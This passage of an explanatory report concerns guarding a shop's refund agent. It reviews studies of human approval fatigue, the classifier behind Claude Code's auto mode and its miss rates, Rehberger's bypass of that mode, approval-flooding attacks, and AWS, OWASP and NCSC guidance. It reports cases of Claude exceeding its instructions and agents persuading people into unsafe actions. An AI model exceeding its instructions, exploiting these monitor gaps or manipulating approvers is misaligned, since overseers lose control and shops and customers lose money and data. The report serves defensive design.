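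Other studies suggest why people approve so many requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore permanently allow an action that someone approved only because they were tired.

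In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
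| A model approved some actions and sent the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person set rules beforehand, and could choose to be asked | About 40% | 10.9 |

In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so every failure happened because a person approved the action. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that asking a person about an unrequested action doesn't guarantee that they will decide correctly.

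Trained staff with a written refund policy might do much better than the participants in these studies. The shop could find out by occasionally adding a made-up wrongful refund to the review queue and recording whether staff catch it. The software must never pay out these test refunds, even if staff approve them.

An attacker may also deliberately tire the approver by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues limited how many approvals could be pending and locked out requesters after repeated denials, but floods of requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. The shop should combine repeated requests about one order into a single case, so that a customer who asks ten times doesn't get ten chances of approval.

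### Automated approval in place of a person

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for several of its plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. The classifier judges most other actions in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged.

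The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and prompts the user.

The two stages together had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. But they missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

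In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate when they deliberately made each task's permitted scope unclear. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project and never reached the classifier.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
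| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | Ji and colleagues |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% | Ji and colleagues |

These rates differ mainly because the tests contain different actions, although Anthropic also improved the classifier between some of the tests. The classifier seems much better at spotting an obvious danger than at working out the limits of someone's permission. The security researcher Johann Rehberger later got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, in sets of only five runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode was "not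 a security guarantee".

Automated approval is therefore a reasonable replacement for a person who clicks through dozens of routine prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The poor results from human testers don't contradict this advice, because carefully checking one important change is a different task from answering a fiftieth prompt.

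The shop would need to adapt the design because auto mode, like CaMeL, trusts the user. Auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what they have authorised. In the shop, a second model should receive the order record and the policy, and treat the customer's messages as claims to assess. The refund check would still have to approve the payment.

### What the official guidance recommends

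In *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, AWS advises against relying on prompts alone for authorisation, because attackers can manipulate them. It recommends a deterministic check before every tool call that refuses any call no rule permits. Human review should also be part of the code that carries out the action, with a time limit and a second person to contact if the first doesn't respond. AWS suggests running new rules on live traffic in log-only mode before enforcing them. AWS sells products that do this, but the advice doesn't depend on using them.

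The list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is mainly useful for finding risks a developer has overlooked. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list's central principle is "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs. It also recommends strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight. Auth0 explains that one of the list's ten risks is that an agent may persuade people to take unsafe actions, so human oversight can also fail.

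Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This suits the shop because it protects against dishonest customers as well as planted instructions. The agent can do only what a customer may do while it handles that customer's message, and it can't pay refunds while it reads a supplier's email. David C also warns that some risk will remain, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

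NIST warned in 2025 that detectors may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor, and Yang's results for pairs of judges are consistent with this. Most of the other advice has less direct support.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise tool calls outside the prompt | AWS, David C | Tests, including the banking contest in which code allowed no forbidden payments |
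| Limit the agent's tools and autonomy | OWASP, AWS | Security practice, with a few tests by vendors |
| Reduce privileges when reading someone's text | David C | A design argument, with some support from tests of information-flow control |
| Have people approve important actions | OWASP, AWS | Security practice, with tests that give mixed results |
| Limit request rates, keep logs and respond to refused calls | AWS, David C | Mostly security practice |
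| Review permissions every quarter | AWS | Security practice |

Advice based on practice can be sound. Companies have long used access control and logging against human attackers, and most of the reasons for using them also apply to agents. But the shop can't learn from established practice how many refused requests should trigger a lock, or how many approvals a person can review well in an hour.

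### Limiting the damage

A rate limit reduces an attacker's chances as well as the load on the system. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, cutting five attempts to two would halve the chance of any success, from 56% to 28%. After two refusals, the shop could send every later request about that order to staff. Like the refund totals, the limit should carry over between chats for the same order and customer.

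The shop could also cap the total that the agent pays each day without human approval. With a cap of £10,000, staff would have to approve any refunds beyond that total, so an attack that got past every other layer could take at most £10,000 before someone looked. The cap has to be well above the normal daily total, or staff would have too many refunds to review on busy days.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. The shop could hold a refund for a day before sending the money, or issue store credit that it can cancel. It could keep the old address after a change and notify the customer by an existing contact method. The agent can't take back a stranger's address after disclosing it, so disclosure needs stronger prevention than a small refund does. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should tell users whether they could recover from an action. That information would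 also help staff decide where to focus their attention.

David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. AWS recommends alarms for sudden rises in refused calls. In the shop, one refused refund is probably a mistake, but 30 in an hour on other people's orders would justify an investigation.

When an alarm turns out to be real, staff should first switch off the affected tool and cancel the agent's credentials. Customers should still be able to ask questions during this time. Staff can then search for other sessions with the same pattern, stop pending refunds and tell anyone whose data the agent disclosed. Before turning the tool back on, the developer should add the call that got past the refund check to that check's tests. The shop should rehearse these steps, since an untested off switch may not work.

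### The privacy cost of logs

Investigators may need the whole conversation. David C suggests that logs may have to include the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls. But customers type addresses, phone numbers and sometimes medical details into a chat, and the lookup tool adds more personal data. A complete log can hold the data the shop's filters are meant to protect, and anyone who breaks into it gets many customers' records at once.

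*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists trace minimisation, which means keeping less of this record, as one of its privacy controls. The shop could keep two logs. A decision log would hold the time, account, order, requested action and verdict, which is enough to count refused calls and enforce limits. A conversation log would hold the full text for a shorter period, such as 30 days, and only staff investigating a case could access it.

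Masking the conversation log would help but would miss some personal data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 84% of the personal data in one set of English support text, so a log masked at that rate would still contain about one in six personal details. Replacing values from the database with random stand-ins would be safer.

Deleting the text after 30 days would also remove evidence of slower attacks. If a customer gave a different story about the same order every two months, the decision log would contain the repeated requests but not the conflicting stories. The shop could keep a short, structured reason with each request, such as "arrived broken" or "never arrived", and delete the rest of the conversation.
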